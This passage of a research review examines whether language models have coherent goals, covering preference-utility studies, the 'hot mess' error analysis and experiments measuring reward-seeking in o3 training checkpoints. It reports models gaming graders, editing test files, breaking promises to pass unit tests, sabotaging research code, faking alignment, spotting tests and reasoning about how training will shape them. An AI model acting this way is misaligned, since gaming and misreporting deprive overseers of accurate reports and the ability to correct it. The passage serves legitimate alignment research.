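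The 500 outcomes form 124,750 pairs, so the researchers asked only about those likely to be most informative. They usually asked each question ten times, and they presented each pair in both orders because models sometimes favor one answer letter. When GPT-4o had no clear preference, it often chose A whichever outcome came first, while Claude 3.5 Sonnet strongly favored B. Averaging over both orders turns such answers into an even split, which Mazeika and colleagues interpret as indifference.

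They first looked for preference cycles like the coffee drinker's. A model that chose at random would produce a cycle in a quarter of all sets of three outcomes, because two of the eight possible combinations of pairwise choices are cycles. In the largest models, the probability of a cycle was below 1 percent.

The researchers then asked whether a single scale could explain all of a model's choices. They used a Thurstonian model, which gives each outcome an average utility μ and a variance σ². At each comparison, the utility of each outcome varies randomly around its average, following a bell curve, and the higher one wins. The probability of choosing x over y is then

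P(x over y) = Φ( (μ(x) − μ(y)) / √(σ²(x) + σ²(y)) )

where Φ is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below a given value. Suppose the average utility is 1.0 for a kayak, 0.4 for a horse and −0.6 for a job as a fry cook, and each variance is 0.5. The square root is then 1. The model should choose the kayak over the horse 73 percent of the time, the horse over the job 84 percent, and the kayak over the job 95 percent.

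One set of averages and variances has to account for every comparison, so a model's choices could fit poorly. The accuracy with which the fitted utilities predicted which of two outcomes a model would favor rose steadily with model size. Larger models also expressed more decisive preferences. Probes could recover the utilities from the internal activity of large models nearly as accurately as the researchers had fitted them from the choices. As with the maps in the grid world, recovering the utilities doesn't show that they guide what a model does.

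*How AI Systems Think About Education* (Autenrieth, 2026) applied the method to a newer model, GPT-5.1, using 144 descriptions of how an AI might teach. The model compared each of the 10,296 pairs ten times. Its choices were free of cycles in 99.78 percent of the sampled sets of three, and the fitted utilities predicted 92.79 percent of its preferences. This confirms that a later model can be highly consistent, but the test was fairly easy. For each teaching principle, one description followed it, one was neutral and one violated it, so a general sense of good teaching would be enough to settle many of the comparisons. The study also can't show a trend because it tested only one model.

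### Lotteries and means to an end

Mazeika and colleagues also tested whether models value gambles as an expected-utility maximizer would. They used the models' choices to estimate the utility of each gamble, then compared it with the expected utility of the prizes. The gap was smaller in models that scored higher on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice test of knowledge. The same was true for events with no stated probabilities. For example, the utility of a Democrat winning the 2028 presidential election was close to the average for the individual candidates.

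To look for instrumental values, the researchers wrote 20 small scenarios, each with two starting states and two endings. One start might lead to the good ending 70 percent of the time and the other 20 percent. If the good ending is worth 10 and the bad one 0, a system that values the starts only as means should value them at 7 and 2. For each model, the researchers searched for the ending values that best reproduced its utilities. The remaining mismatch was smaller in more capable models, but it stayed large when the researchers substituted unrealistic probabilities, such as hard work making a promotion less likely.

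Mazeika and colleagues see this as a sign of emerging goal-directed planning, but the test doesn't rule out another explanation. People tend to write approvingly about things that usually lead to good results, so a model could rate hard work highly without working out where it leads.

The most direct evidence about behavior came from open-ended questions, such as which painting a model would save from a fire in a particular museum. The largest models' answers matched the option with the highest utility more than 60 percent of the time. This shows that the ranking carries over from multiple-choice answers to written ones, but the questions tested only stated choices, not actions.

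Another result bears on the argument that agents will try to preserve their goals. Mazeika and colleagues described futures in which a model's preference between two outcomes had reversed. Larger models disliked these futures more when the original preference was strong. The researchers point out that this doesn't show that models resist such changes.

A simple program could pass the tests for cycles and fit by rating how pleasant each sentence sounds and picking the one with the higher rating. Its choices would contain no cycles and a single scale would explain them, but it would do nothing to bring about pleasant events. Consistent choices show that a model ranks descriptions in a fairly stable way, which is not enough to show that it has a goal.

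Some of the increase in coherence with size may simply be an increase in comprehension, since a model that barely understands two descriptions can't rank them consistently. Mazeika and colleagues also found that the utilities of larger models became more alike, even across developers, and they suggest that overlapping training text is the cause. This would make sense if larger models were getting better at learning the same human judgments about what is good or bad news.

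### How the question affects the answer

Mazeika and colleagues translated the questions into six other languages, added typing errors, relabeled the options and inserted the questions into long records of programming work. The utilities of GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini remained highly correlated across these versions.

Changing the available answers can matter much more. Mazeika and colleagues reported that GPT-4o would trade roughly ten lives in the United States for one in Japan. *Randomness, Not Representation* (2025) found a hierarchy of countries on a four-point scale that required a preference, but much more uniform scores on a five-point scale with a neutral midpoint. *An Investigation of Model Coherence* (Graham, Barsheshat and colleagues, 2026) reports that GPT-4o chose the neutral option in every comparison.

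Models often give neutral answers when they have the option. In *Mind the Gap* (2026), 24 models could answer "equal preference" or "depends" to questions about their preferences, and between 48.2 and 100 percent of their answers were neutral, depending on the model. But *To Compare, or Not to Compare* (2026) found that in tests of social bias, a neutral option rarely shifted the results by more than 5 percentage points, so models that did commit to an answer showed much the same preferences as they did without it.

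Averaging over both orders of the options correctly shows that a model is indifferent only if the model keeps choosing the same letter or chooses at random. Graham and colleagues suggest that an indifferent model may instead rely on weak cues, such as associations with a country's name. Averaging wouldn't remove those cues, because they would be the same in both orders. The model could therefore rank countries consistently even if it had no real preference between the lives of people in them.

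Offering a neutral answer doesn't completely solve the problem, because models may not use it when they should. *Preference Reasoning under Indeterminacy in Large Language Models* (2026) included selection problems with no valid solution, for which the correct answer was "none of the above". GPT-5.2 gave that answer 61 percent of the time and Claude Sonnet 4.5 only 3 percent. On questions about undetermined preferences, switching between multiple choice and free text made a statistically clear difference in 39 of 79 comparisons.

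The original question, which state of the world the model would prefer, is also ambiguous because it doesn't specify that choosing one rules out the other. A model might therefore treat "a person is saved from a terminal illness" and "you receive $30" as two pieces of news and pick the more surprising one. When a reader reran part of the experiment and spelled out who would die under each option, GPT-4o's exchange rate between American and Japanese lives fell from about six to one to less than two to one, though the order of the countries stayed the same. The ranking may therefore be more reliable than the size of the differences.

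### Testing preferences with improved options

In *Incoherent Values?*, Ajayi, Chowdhury and Lazar (2026) tested whether models' preferences carry over to new cases. If a model prefers A to B, it should normally also prefer an improved A to B. The researchers took 100 of Mazeika and colleagues' outcomes and wrote three worse and three better versions of each, changing only the feature that made it attractive. They had models choose between each of the seven versions and each of 30 other statements, 20 times per pair. A model passed the test for a given statement if its probability of choosing the outcome never fell as the outcome improved.

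| Model | Passed with reasoning off | Passed with reasoning on |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 Nano | 25.3% | 58.2% |
| GPT-5.4 Mini | 54.1% | 74.3% |
| GPT-5.4 | 41.3% | 58.6% |

Reasoning before answering helped every model, but the largest was less consistent than Mini with or without it. Ajayi and colleagues conclude that coherence does not simply emerge as models become more capable. They suggest that the techniques developers use to train small models from larger ones may make the small models more consistent.

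A model fails the test if its percentage drops at any of the six steps in the series, even from 50 to 48 percent. If each step independently had a 5 percent chance of a drop, a model would pass about 74 percent of the time (0.95^6), which is Mini's score with reasoning. Many of these small drops would not create a cycle, because the model would still choose the same option most of the time, so the results are compatible with a low rate of cycles. They weaken the claim that coherence rises steadily with scale, although three models from one developer can't establish a general pattern.

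### Splitting errors into bias and variance

In 2023, Jascha Sohl-Dickstein proposed the "hot mess" theory, which holds that as entities become more intelligent, their behavior tends to become less coherent and harder to explain by a single goal. In a survey, one group of people ranked AI models, animals, well-known humans and organizations by intelligence, and separate groups ranked them by coherence. The entities ranked as more intelligent tended to be ranked as less coherent.

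These impressions may partly reflect how many aims an entity has. A company with a hundred projects looks less unified than a thermostat, but its projects don't necessarily undermine one another. A less coherent entity can also be more effective than a more coherent one if it is more capable. *Notes on the hot mess theory of AI misalignment* describes Sohl-Dickstein's suggestion that effective capability is roughly total capability multiplied by the fraction an entity uses coherently. By that rule, an entity that uses half of its 100 units of capability coherently is more effective than one that uses 90 percent of its 40 units coherently.

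Sohl-Dickstein and the other researchers on Hägele's team then tested the theory on language models. They gave a model the same question many times and split its error into two parts:

Error = Bias² + Variance

Bias is how far the model's average answer is from the correct one, and variance is how much its answers differ from one attempt to the next. Error-incoherence is the share of the error that comes from variance:

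Error-incoherence = total variance / total error

Suppose a model answers a yes/no question correctly 60 percent of the time, and each answer scores 1 if correct and 0 if wrong.

1. The average score is 0.6, so the bias is 0.4 and the squared bias is 0.16.
2. The variance is 0.6 × 0.4, or 0.24.
3. The total error is 0.40.
4. Error-incoherence is 0.24 / 0.40, or 0.6.

For a single question of this kind, error-incoherence equals the model's accuracy. With accuracy *p*, the squared bias is (1 − p)² and the variance is p(1 − p). They add up to 1 − p, so the variance is a fraction *p* of the total. With several questions, error-incoherence depends on how the errors are distributed across them.

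| Model | Accuracy on question 1 | Accuracy on question 2 | Average error | Error-incoherence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always fails the same question | 100% | 0% | 0.50 | 0 |
| Guesses on both | 50% | 50% | 0.50 | 0.5 |
| Usually right on both | 90% | 90% | 0.10 | 0.9 |

An error-incoherence score near 0 means that a model makes the same mistakes every time, whether it makes few or many. The best model in the table has the highest score because its few mistakes are unpredictable.

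### Longer reasoning and larger models

Hägele and colleagues tested Claude Sonnet 4, o3-mini, o4-mini and the Qwen3 family on several kinds of tasks. Each question in MMLU and in GPQA, a set of difficult science questions, has one correct answer. In SWE-bench, an agent tries to repair real software, and the researchers recorded which automated tests each repair passed. They also used questions about safety, such as whether a model would accept changes to its training objectives. They generally collected at least 30 answers per question. For the multiple-choice tasks, they used a version of the split designed for probabilities, and other versions gave similar results.

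The researchers' clearest finding was that error-incoherence was higher on questions where models reasoned longer or took more actions, across the tasks and frontier models they tested. Harder questions usually take longer, so they also compared attempts at the same question. The longer half of the attempts was much more incoherent than the shorter half, although average accuracy was similar.

That comparison rules out differences in question difficulty, but it doesn't show that longer reasoning causes inconsistency, because a model may reason longer on attempts where it happens to be unsure. *Another short critique of the Anthropic hot mess paper* suggests instead that short arguments may plausibly support only one or two of the available answers, while long arguments can support more. The pattern would then come from the questions rather than the models.

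By contrast, deliberately giving models more room to reason slightly reduced error-incoherence for every model except Sonnet 4. Combining several attempts reduced it more. In the 60 percent example, averaging ten independent answers leaves the squared bias at 0.16 but cuts the variance to 0.024, so error-incoherence falls from 0.6 to 0.13. An agent can't always combine attempts, because it may not be able to undo an action and try again.

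Hägele and colleagues describe the relationship between intelligence and error-incoherence as "inconsistent". In the Qwen3 family, which they tested up to 32 billion parameters, larger models were more accurate on questions of every difficulty. As the models grew, their errors became more coherent on easy questions and tended to become less coherent on the hardest ones, though that last trend was noisy.

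Hägele and colleagues found a clearer trend in an artificial task, where they trained small networks to imitate a program that moves step by step toward the lowest point of a mathematical surface. Larger networks got closer to that point, and their bias fell faster than their variance. The researchers conclude that the networks learned the correct target faster than they learned to follow a long path to it reliably. This is the opposite of the worry that a system will become a skilled optimizer before it learns the right objective. But these networks copied examples of good steps, so the result may not apply to a system that has to work out its target from rewards.

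### Whether inconsistent errors bear on goals

*Anthropic's "Hot Mess" paper overstates its case*, a post by RobertM on the forum LessWrong, objects that the measure ignores how often a model fails. A model with a variance of 0.001 and a bias of 0.000001 would count as almost completely incoherent, even though it would hardly ever make a mistake. RobertM also points out that in another family, Gemma 3, error-incoherence fell with size on four of five groups of questions and rose slightly only on the hardest.

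The example is a good reason not to treat error-incoherence as a measure of how disorganized a model is. The score can rise as a model improves, even if its answers become more consistent in the ordinary sense. If accuracy on a yes/no question rises from 60 to 90 percent, the chance that two answers agree rises from 52 to 82 percent, but error-incoherence also rises, from 0.6 to 0.9. Graham and colleagues reanalyzed the study's data and report that most conventional measures of consistency show the opposite trend with model size.

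Replying to *Anthropic's "Hot Mess" paper overstates its case*, one of the researchers agreed that "coherence" had caused confusion and suggested "cross-sample error-consistency" as a more precise term. *The Hot Mess of AI* used "incoherence" in its conference abstract and "error-incoherence" in its revised version. Another reply defended the study's relevance, arguing that a powerful model is less likely to keep pursuing the same unwanted outcome if its rare failures differ from one attempt to the next.

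This is a reasonable point about failures, but neither bias nor variance corresponds neatly to a goal. A model that always gives the same wrong answer to a chemistry question may just have learned the wrong fact, while one that gives varied answers may be pursuing the intended goal with limited skill. *The hot mess paper conflates three distinct failure modes* adds that variance combines failures that have different causes and would need different remedies.

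The measure might also miss a hidden goal. The researchers respond that a deceptive model would consistently produce an unwanted outcome, which would count as bias. That is true once the model acts on its goal. But while it is behaving well to avoid correction, it would try to answer test questions correctly, and its remaining mistakes could be as random as any other model's.

The results provide some evidence that wrong goals do not cause most of a language model's errors on hard tasks. An agent with a wrong goal, like the one that ignored the coin in CoinRun, would tend to fail in the same way each time, so bias should dominate its errors. In many of these tests, bias did not dominate. But Hägele and colleagues chose tasks with clear correct answers and believe that training had not rewarded the wrong thing on them. Where training does reward the wrong thing, they expect the resulting bias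 to dominate as models improve.

### Consistency on clear questions

Graham and colleagues tried to measure incoherence without counting ambiguity or indifference. They wrote 175 short, clear questions that either had high stakes or had an obviously desirable answer, and asked each model every question 20 times. Another model, Claude Opus 4.8, grouped the answers so that those in different groups contradicted each other. The researchers measured how spread out the answers were across these groups using entropy, which is 0 if all 20 answers are compatible. If 18 answers take one position and 2 take another, the entropy is 0.33, equivalent to about 1.4 equally common positions.

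Leading models from OpenAI and Anthropic averaged 0.06, or about 1.06 positions per question. Depending on the model, all 20 answers were compatible on 71 to 94 percent of questions. These scores suggest that some of the inconsistency in earlier studies came from the questions. They don't prove that the models are coherent in general, because Graham and colleagues designed the test to catch only serious contradictions.

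A model's size doesn't determine how coherent it is. The same test gave very different results for versions of GPT-4.1 that researchers had trained further on narrow sets of examples. When asked to describe itself 20 times, the original model gave compatible answers every time, but a version trained to write insecure code gave five incompatible identities. Adding ordinary examples to the training data restored consistency in versions trained on politically slanted answers about economics, the only ones where the researchers tried it.

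Neither scaling study isolates capability. The models that Mazeika and colleagues compared differ in age, training data and later training as well as size. Hägele and colleagues reduced this problem by comparing models within a family, but they call size an imperfect proxy for intelligence. Developers can also make a model more capable without making it larger, for example through reinforcement learning, and the trends with size don't show how that affects coherence.

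### Why both findings can hold

The same answers could produce both studies' results. Suppose a language model chooses A over B 60 percent of the time, B over C 60 percent and A over C 69 percent. These preferences contain no cycle, and the Thurstonian model fits them almost perfectly. If the same choices were answers to test questions whose correct answers are A, B and A, the error-incoherence would be about 0.63, so most of the language model's error would come from variance.

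Mazeika and colleagues average a model's answers to each question and then test whether the averages are consistent with one another. Hägele and colleagues measure what share of a model's errors comes from the variation that this averaging removes. A larger model can therefore rank outcomes more consistently while a growing share of its remaining errors on hard problems is unpredictable.

The papers' findings also agree more than their titles suggest. Larger models gave more decisive answers to simple questions about preferences, and their errors on easy test questions became more coherent. Ajayi and colleagues found that turning reasoning on made preferences more consistent, and Hägele and colleagues found that allowing more reasoning usually reduced error-incoherence slightly. The increase in error-incoherence appeared when a model happened to reason longer than usual.

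Neither study measured whether a model keeps working toward an outcome when something gets in the way. To connect a consistent ranking with a goal, researchers would have to show that the ranking predicts what a model works for. Zhou and Ackerman's writing competitions came closer to testing this, and models wrote no better for outcomes they ranked high than for ones they ranked low.

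## Changes in what models pursue during reinforcement learning

Comparisons between different language models can't isolate the effect of reinforcement learning. Researchers can get closer by testing one model's checkpoints, the copies that developers save during training. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer et al., 2026) used this method to study whether reinforcement learning was leading o3, a reasoning model that OpenAI released in 2025, to pursue its grader's approval rather than what users and developers wanted. The team came from OpenAI and Apollo Research, which tests AI models for deception.

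Their checkpoints come from o3's capabilities training, before any safety training. None of them is the model OpenAI released.

### Reasoning about graders

The first sign of a change appeared in the reasoning that o3 writes before it answers. *Metagaming matters for training, evaluation, and oversight* (Schoen and Nitishinskaya, 2026), also published on OpenAI's alignment blog, uses "metagaming" to mean reasoning about feedback or oversight that lies outside the story of the task. For example, a model fixing a bug might try to guess what hidden tests will check. Such reasoning became more common during part of o3's capabilities training, in games and ability tests as well as alignment tests. The talk *Eval Awareness is Becoming a Problem* reports that a narrower kind of reasoning, in which the model considers that it may be in a test, rose from 2 percent at an early checkpoint to 20.6 percent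 at a late one.

Metagaming is not itself a goal. A student who works out what an exam will cover may care only about the grade, or may love the subject and not want to fail. Schoen and Nitishinskaya describe metagaming as broadly useful reasoning that is not harmful in itself. A critical response, *models may behave differently in graded episodes a tirade*, quotes their statement that successful cheating remained very rare in training over the same period.

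Written reasoning also leaves out some of what influences a model's actions. In tests that Højmark and colleagues designed to provoke reward-seeking, two o3 checkpoints wrote about graders in 30 to 32 percent of transcripts but took a final action aimed at the grader in 39 to 42 percent, so some of those actions came without any written reasoning about graders.

Researchers also can't simply tell a model what the grader wants and watch what it does, because a capable model may recognize the test. One model appeared loyal to users when it sided with them over what it was told the grader wanted, but it did so because it thought graders would reward siding with users. Apollo Research's *A Science of Scheming* draws no conclusion from the low rate of misbehavior in OpenAI's newer GPT-6 Astra, partly because the model mentioned the possibility of a test in 41 to 51 percent of samples.

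### Giving two copies opposite beliefs

Højmark and colleagues therefore measure reward-seeking by changing what a model believes about its grader and seeing how much its behavior shifts to match. They change the belief with synthetic document finetuning, which trains the model to predict invented articles, memos and papers that treat a claim as true. The model learns the claim much as it learned facts in pretraining, so the later test doesn't have to mention it.

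One version of the experiment uses two ways of building a list in the programming language Python. A comprehension does it in a single line, and a for-loop does it step by step.

1. The researchers describe a fictional world in which OpenAI's automatic grader gives higher scores to comprehensions, while users prefer loops.
2. A language model expands the description into about 4,600 documents for the grader and as many for the users.
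3. One copy of the model trains on these documents.
4. A second copy trains on documents in which the grader prefers loops and users prefer comprehensions.
5. Both copies do the same programming tasks, and the researchers count how often each one uses comprehensions.

The measure is the difference between the two copies:

gap = rate(grader prefers comprehensions, users prefer loops) − rate(grader prefers loops, users prefer comprehensions)

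If the first copy uses comprehensions in 70 percent of its programs and the second in 40 percent, the gap is 30 points toward the grader's preference. A negative gap would mean that the model follows users' preferences over the grader's. The documents describe only what each party prefers and never show an AI system acting on those preferences, so the copies have no such behavior to imitate.

The two parties have to disagree because a model may otherwise infer one party's wishes from the other's. In an early experiment, a model trained to please OpenAI's leadership read documents in which European Union law favored comprehensions. It concluded that the leadership must endorse the law, and started writing comprehensions. A model whose goal is to please users could likewise infer that they want whatever the grader rewards. It can't easily infer this after reading thousands of documents in which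 users want the opposite.

Percentage points understate changes near 0 and 100 percent, so the researchers often report the gap in log-odds, the natural logarithm of p / (1 − p). An increase from 50 to 59 percent adds 0.36 to the log-odds, while an increase from 90 to 99 percent adds 2.40.

To check the method, Højmark and colleagues trained three versions of OpenAI's open-weight model gpt-oss-120b: one to please users, one to please the grader and one to please OpenAI's leadership. On short Python tasks, the gaps correctly indicated which party each version had learned to please. For example, when the grader and users disagreed, the version trained to please the grader had a gap of 81 points in the grader's favor. But on three other sets of tasks, the version trained to please users leaned slightly toward the grader. They attribute this to weak training and the original model's existing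 lean toward the grader, which is plausible because this version leaned more toward users than the original model did. Still, the result means that the sign of a gap can mislead when a preference is weak, so changes in the gap are more informative than its absolute size.

### The o3 checkpoints

The main experiment used four checkpoints, three choices of coding style and four parties. The fourth party was a fictional EU regulation, which served as a control because there is little reason for it to affect how a model writes code. For each choice, the researchers put every pair of parties on opposite sides, in both arrangements, so they trained 36 copies of each checkpoint. They then ran the copies on 14 coding evaluations. Ten of these involved a morally awkward situation, such as deciding whether to falsify a compliance report, but this experiment measured only the style of the code.

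Averaged over the 14 evaluations, the gap in the grader's favor grew from the early to the late checkpoints, whether the grader was compared with users, OpenAI's leadership or the EU regulation. The gaps among those three changed comparatively little, so the model had not just become more responsive to authorities in general.

Better memory for the documents could still produce part of this pattern. If a model always favors the grader but treats users and leadership alike, its gap for the grader will grow as it recalls the documents better, while its gap between users and leadership will stay at zero. Højmark and colleagues examined several such explanations, including better learning from the documents and longer reasoning, and concluded that none adequately accounts for the change.

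The trend also varied by task. It was clear and nearly steady on short Python tasks and on a task about keeping a promise. On harder programming exercises and on coding tasks that included a moral dilemma, the gap grew for some pairs of parties and was uncertain or slightly negative for others. The researchers don't know why. These tasks may prompt less reward-seeking, or the model may recall the documents less often while working on them.

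Coding style is harmless, so a second experiment tested honesty. In one set of documents, the grader rewarded finishing the task by any means, while OpenAI's leadership demanded honesty. In the other set, the two parties swapped preferences. The model then had to promise a supervisor that it would not use a file-editing tool that it needed for its coding task.

| Checkpoint | Broke the promise when the grader rewarded completion | Broke the promise when the grader rewarded honesty | Gap |
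|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Late | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

In one transcript that the researchers picked by hand, the late checkpoint recalled that the leadership regarded any broken commitment as a failure. It then reasoned that the grader's unit tests would fail if it stopped, so it made the promise and broke it. In a second task, where the model faced bad consequences unless it falsified regulatory reports, the gap was again small for the early checkpoint and large for the late one.

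The late checkpoint already broke the promise at close to the 87 percent rate before it trained on any documents, so the documents did not teach it to be dishonest. Its behavior changed when it learned that the grader rewarded honesty, even though the same documents described a leadership that wanted the task done. On the early checkpoint, both sets of documents lowered the rate well below its starting point. Højmark and colleagues suspect that so much text about honesty made honesty more prominent in general. The rates therefore don't show how often either checkpoint would break a promise in normal use, and only the difference between the two copies measures the effect of the belief.

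The result comes from one training run of one model family, on tasks much shorter than the projects that developers now give to agents. Højmark and colleagues had to adjust their documents and training recipe many times before the method worked reliably, so a small gap in another model could mean either that it doesn't seek reward or that the documents failed to change its beliefs. Some party they didn't include, such as OpenAI's published rules for its models, might have more influence than the grader. The researchers also assume that training each copy on the documents changed only its beliefs about the parties, but they did not broadly compare the copies with the originals on unrelated tasks.

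### Training that rewards cheating

If the method measures reward-seeking, models that have learned to cheat for reward should have larger gaps. Redwood Research, an AI safety organization, had trained two such models from gpt-oss-120b and Kimi K2.5, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. Unit tests scored the models' programs, and nothing checked how the programs passed, so both models learned to edit the test files.

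On the choice between comprehensions and loops, the average gap in the grader's favor rose from 33 points in the original gpt-oss-120b to 86 points in the version that cheats. For Kimi K2.5 it rose only from 2 to 15 points. This matches the earlier impression of Redwood's researchers that gpt-oss-120b had absorbed the training more deeply. The documents never mentioned test files, so the models must have learned something broader than that particular trick, since it affected even their choice between comprehensions and loops. The effect held on most of the other tasks, though not for Kimi K2.5 on the task with the promise.

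In *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL*, MacDiarmid and colleagues (2025) gave a pretrained model information about ways to cheat, then trained it with reinforcement learning on real coding environments from Anthropic that were open to such cheating. Once the model had learned to cheat, it also misbehaved in ways the training had not rewarded. It cooperated with malicious users, pretended to share its developers' aims and tried to sabotage research code. Ordinary safety training on chat-like prompts made it behave well in conversation, but it still misbehaved on agentic tasks.

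A desire for reward doesn't explain this very well, since sabotaging a research project earns none. The persona account fits better, because a character who cheats is also likely to do other bad things. MacDiarmid and colleagues found support for this account using inoculation prompting, in which the training prompts present cheating as acceptable. The model still learned to cheat, but the wider misbehavior largely disappeared. The rewarded actions were much the same, so how the model generalized depended on what those actions implied about it. Højmark and colleagues caution that inoculation is only a partial remedy and can still lead to unwanted behavior in other settings.

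The o3 checkpoints may have done something similar without help. A commenter on the forum version of Schoen and Nitishinskaya's post, *metagaming matters for training evaluation and oversight*, reports that the model often concluded in its reasoning that its developers really wanted a misaligned action, and wonders whether this is why o3 did not develop a generally malicious character. If so, a model could come to act against its developers' wishes while its reasoning still showed concern for those wishes.

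It is harder to tell from finished models whether reinforcement learning also produces instrumental goals. *Evaluating the Paperclip Maximizer* (He et al., 2025) compares reasoning models such as OpenAI's o1, which owe much of their skill to direct reinforcement learning, with models whose later training relied on human ratings. It hypothesizes that the reasoning models will pursue unintended intermediate goals more often, and describes a model that set out to copy itself after being told to make money. But the two groups also differ in ability and in developer. A model has to reason well to see that a second copy of itself would be useful, so a difference between the groups could arise because the reasoning models are better at finding ways to achieve a goal, not because they have a new one. Comparing checkpoints from a single training run would be a better test here too.

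### A goal, a habit or a skill

Part of what o3 learned is surely a skill that good programmers need, which is inferring the requirements a task leaves unstated. A model with this skill will often think about hidden tests, whatever its goal. But the skill can't explain the contrastive results, because the documents had already supplied the answer. In the transcript about the promise, the late checkpoint recalled what both parties wanted and chose to satisfy the grader.

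A simple habit doesn't explain the model's behavior either. The contrastive method resembles the test with the rat because it changes what a model knows about its grader without rewarding the model for anything. The model changed its behavior to suit the new information, so it must have combined a general tendency to satisfy the grader with a new fact about what would satisfy it.

In a toy test of this tendency, the prompt asked for a random odd number, while a stray block of data indicated that a grader rewarded even ones. The late checkpoint answered 4. When researchers wrote the hint in a notoriously unreadable programming language, the model worked through the code and followed the hint anyway. It still sometimes did so when told explicitly that this would be misaligned, or when warned that people would read its reasoning. In some cases it decided that the warning was a bluff. In other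 tests, both early and late checkpoints searched for or opened the grading script in up to a third of samples.

There is also some internal evidence from other models. *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026), a shorter account of their work, cites Anthropic's reports on two versions of Claude. In Claude Opus 4.8, a monitor that reads the network's activity found signs of grader awareness in about 5 percent of sampled training episodes. Claude Fable 5 increasingly kept track of whether its environment was exploitable. When Anthropic's researchers suppressed the model's representation of the grader, its behavior changed and it earned less reward. This kind of intervention was missing for the language model in the grid world, though it shows only that the representation affects behavior, not that the model seeks approval.

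On coding tasks, "satisfy the grader" meets the behavioral definition of a goal reasonably well, but it is much less clear that models have this goal in every setting. Højmark and colleagues treat reward-seeking as a property of a model on a particular kind of task, since a model might reason about graders when programming and follow ordinary courtesy in a chat. Models often reason about graders when fixing bugs in a codebase, but almost never do so on some very simple coding tasks. In a sample of ordinary ChatGPT traffic, reviewers confirmed metagaming in only about 0.03 percent of the assistant's turns. These observations would fit the if-else mixture that Kokotajlo described, in which a model tries to satisfy the grader when a situation resembles training and pursues something else when it does not. Nobody has yet published a contrastive measurement on conversations or long projects, where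 a general goal would lead to different behavior than a habit of treating certain settings as tests.

### Approval as an end or as a means

The contrastive method can't show whether a model seeks approval for its own sake. A model with some other goal might seek approval so that training doesn't change that goal, and it would respond to information about the grader in the same way. Højmark and colleagues deliberately define reward-seeking to cover both cases.

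Some researchers think that the o3 checkpoints sought the score for its own sake. This would be less alarming, because such a model has no plans beyond the current task. They argue that a model with a secret long-term goal would not cheat so openly on a toy test, where it would gain little and risk exposing that goal. Others reply that the model had not yet received any safety training, so it had not learned that open cheating could have bad consequences for it. A model that wanted approval only as a means to something else could also come to seek it automatically, since doing so worked so well in training. Neither side considers the transcripts conclusive, partly because the model's reasoning about what its testers want is long and convoluted enough to support almost any reading. Models from that period were weak at long tasks, which makes a sustained secret plan unlikely, but this argument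 depends on their limited capability and will not hold for newer models.

Seeking approval in order to protect another goal requires a model to think about what training will do to it. *GLM-5.3 Sometimes Considers How Train-Time Actions Shape Future Behavior* (Højmark and Newman, 2026) reports evidence of such thinking in GLM-5.3, a model from the Chinese developer Z.ai. In ordinary behavioral tests, the model occasionally considered how its actions might change later versions of itself. For example, it reasoned that a bad action now could be reinforced and become more likely in the future. Højmark and Newman call this update-aware reasoning. Nobody had prompted the model to reason this way, and the test environments did not mention training.

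In the examples Højmark and Newman give, GLM-5.3 seemed to be protecting goals it thought its developers shared. A model could use the same reasoning to protect goals its developers don't share, which is the situation Hubinger and colleagues feared. This differs from seeking a high score, because the reasoning was about what the model would be like after the episode ended. If such reasoning consistently guided the model's behavior, that would be a step toward a persistent goal. Højmark and Newman guess, from reading many transcripts, that the habit grew out of metagaming and reward-seeking during reinforcement learning. Testing that guess would require training checkpoints, and they urge developers who see such reasoning during training to disclose it.

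OpenAI has since described an internal model that, during reinforcement learning, reasoned about what training might reinforce, which is called update-aware reasoning. In some examples the model avoided behavior that training could reinforce, and in others it went ahead anyway. It also asked for outputs to be left out of training or for an attempt to receive a negative reward. These examples show that such reasoning can occur during training, but not that it reliably guides the model's behavior.

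In the toy test with odd and even numbers, the released version of o3, which had been through safety training, followed the grader's hint less often than the late checkpoint did. Safety training may have weakened the tendency, or it may have taught the model to recognize tests for it. Højmark and colleagues worry about the second possibility, because a reward-seeking model that correctly guesses what safety graders want will get full marks, so the training will not correct its reward-seeking.

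### New aims or stronger old ones

Reinforcement learning might give a language model new aims or strengthen tendencies from pretraining. Pretraining text describes many students who study for the test and employees who work to please the boss, so the idea of satisfying an evaluator is available before reinforcement learning begins.

A study of changes in ability offers a partial analogy to changes in what models pursue. *Does RL Expand the Capability Boundary of LLM Agents?* (Zhai, Shao et al., 2026) examined whether reinforcement learning lets an agent solve new problems or only makes it more reliable on problems it could already solve. The researchers trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a small open-weight model, to answer questions with a search tool. The hardest questions required two searches in sequence, such as finding a film's director and then the director's nationality. They gave the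 agent 64 attempts at each question, with up to five rounds of searching per attempt, and counted the question as solvable if any attempt succeeded.

| Model | Hard questions solved at least once, out of 100 | Average number of different search sequences per question |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 77 | 40.1 |
| After reinforcement learning | 81 | 45.5 |
| After imitating expert solutions | 73 | 14.7 |

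After reinforcement learning, the agent could solve five new questions but could no longer solve one that it had solved before. Zhai and colleagues conclude that reinforcement learning expanded what the agent could do by shifting probability toward existing strategies that more often led to a right answer, rather than by adding many new ones. Imitation, by contrast, replaced the model's varied searches with a narrow set. The original model assigned fairly high probability to the reinforced model's search queries but lower probability to its reasoning about the results, so most of the change was in how the model used information rather than in what it searched for.

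The expansion is uncertain. If each of the six questions that changed were equally likely to go either way, a split of five to one or more in either direction would occur about 22 percent of the time. On mathematics problems, which the training did not cover, three questions became solvable and three were lost. The original model may also have been able to solve a question that it failed 64 times. With a 0.5 percent chance of success per attempt, it would solve the question at least once in 64 attempts only 27 percent of the time. If training raised the chance per attempt to 5 percent, it would do so 96 percent of the time, and an ability it already had would look new.

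Aims could grow in the same way. Suppose a model tries to satisfy the grader's literal checks in 1 percent of its attempts and tries to do what the user asked in the other 99 percent. The first approach earns a reward 60 percent of the time, and the second earns one 50 percent of the time. If each round of training multiplies each approach's share by its success rate, then rescales the shares to total 100 percent, aiming at the checks will account for about half of all attempts after 25 rounds and 99 percent after 50. Training would have turned a rare tendency already present in the model into its usual aim, which counts as an acquired goal under the definitions used here.

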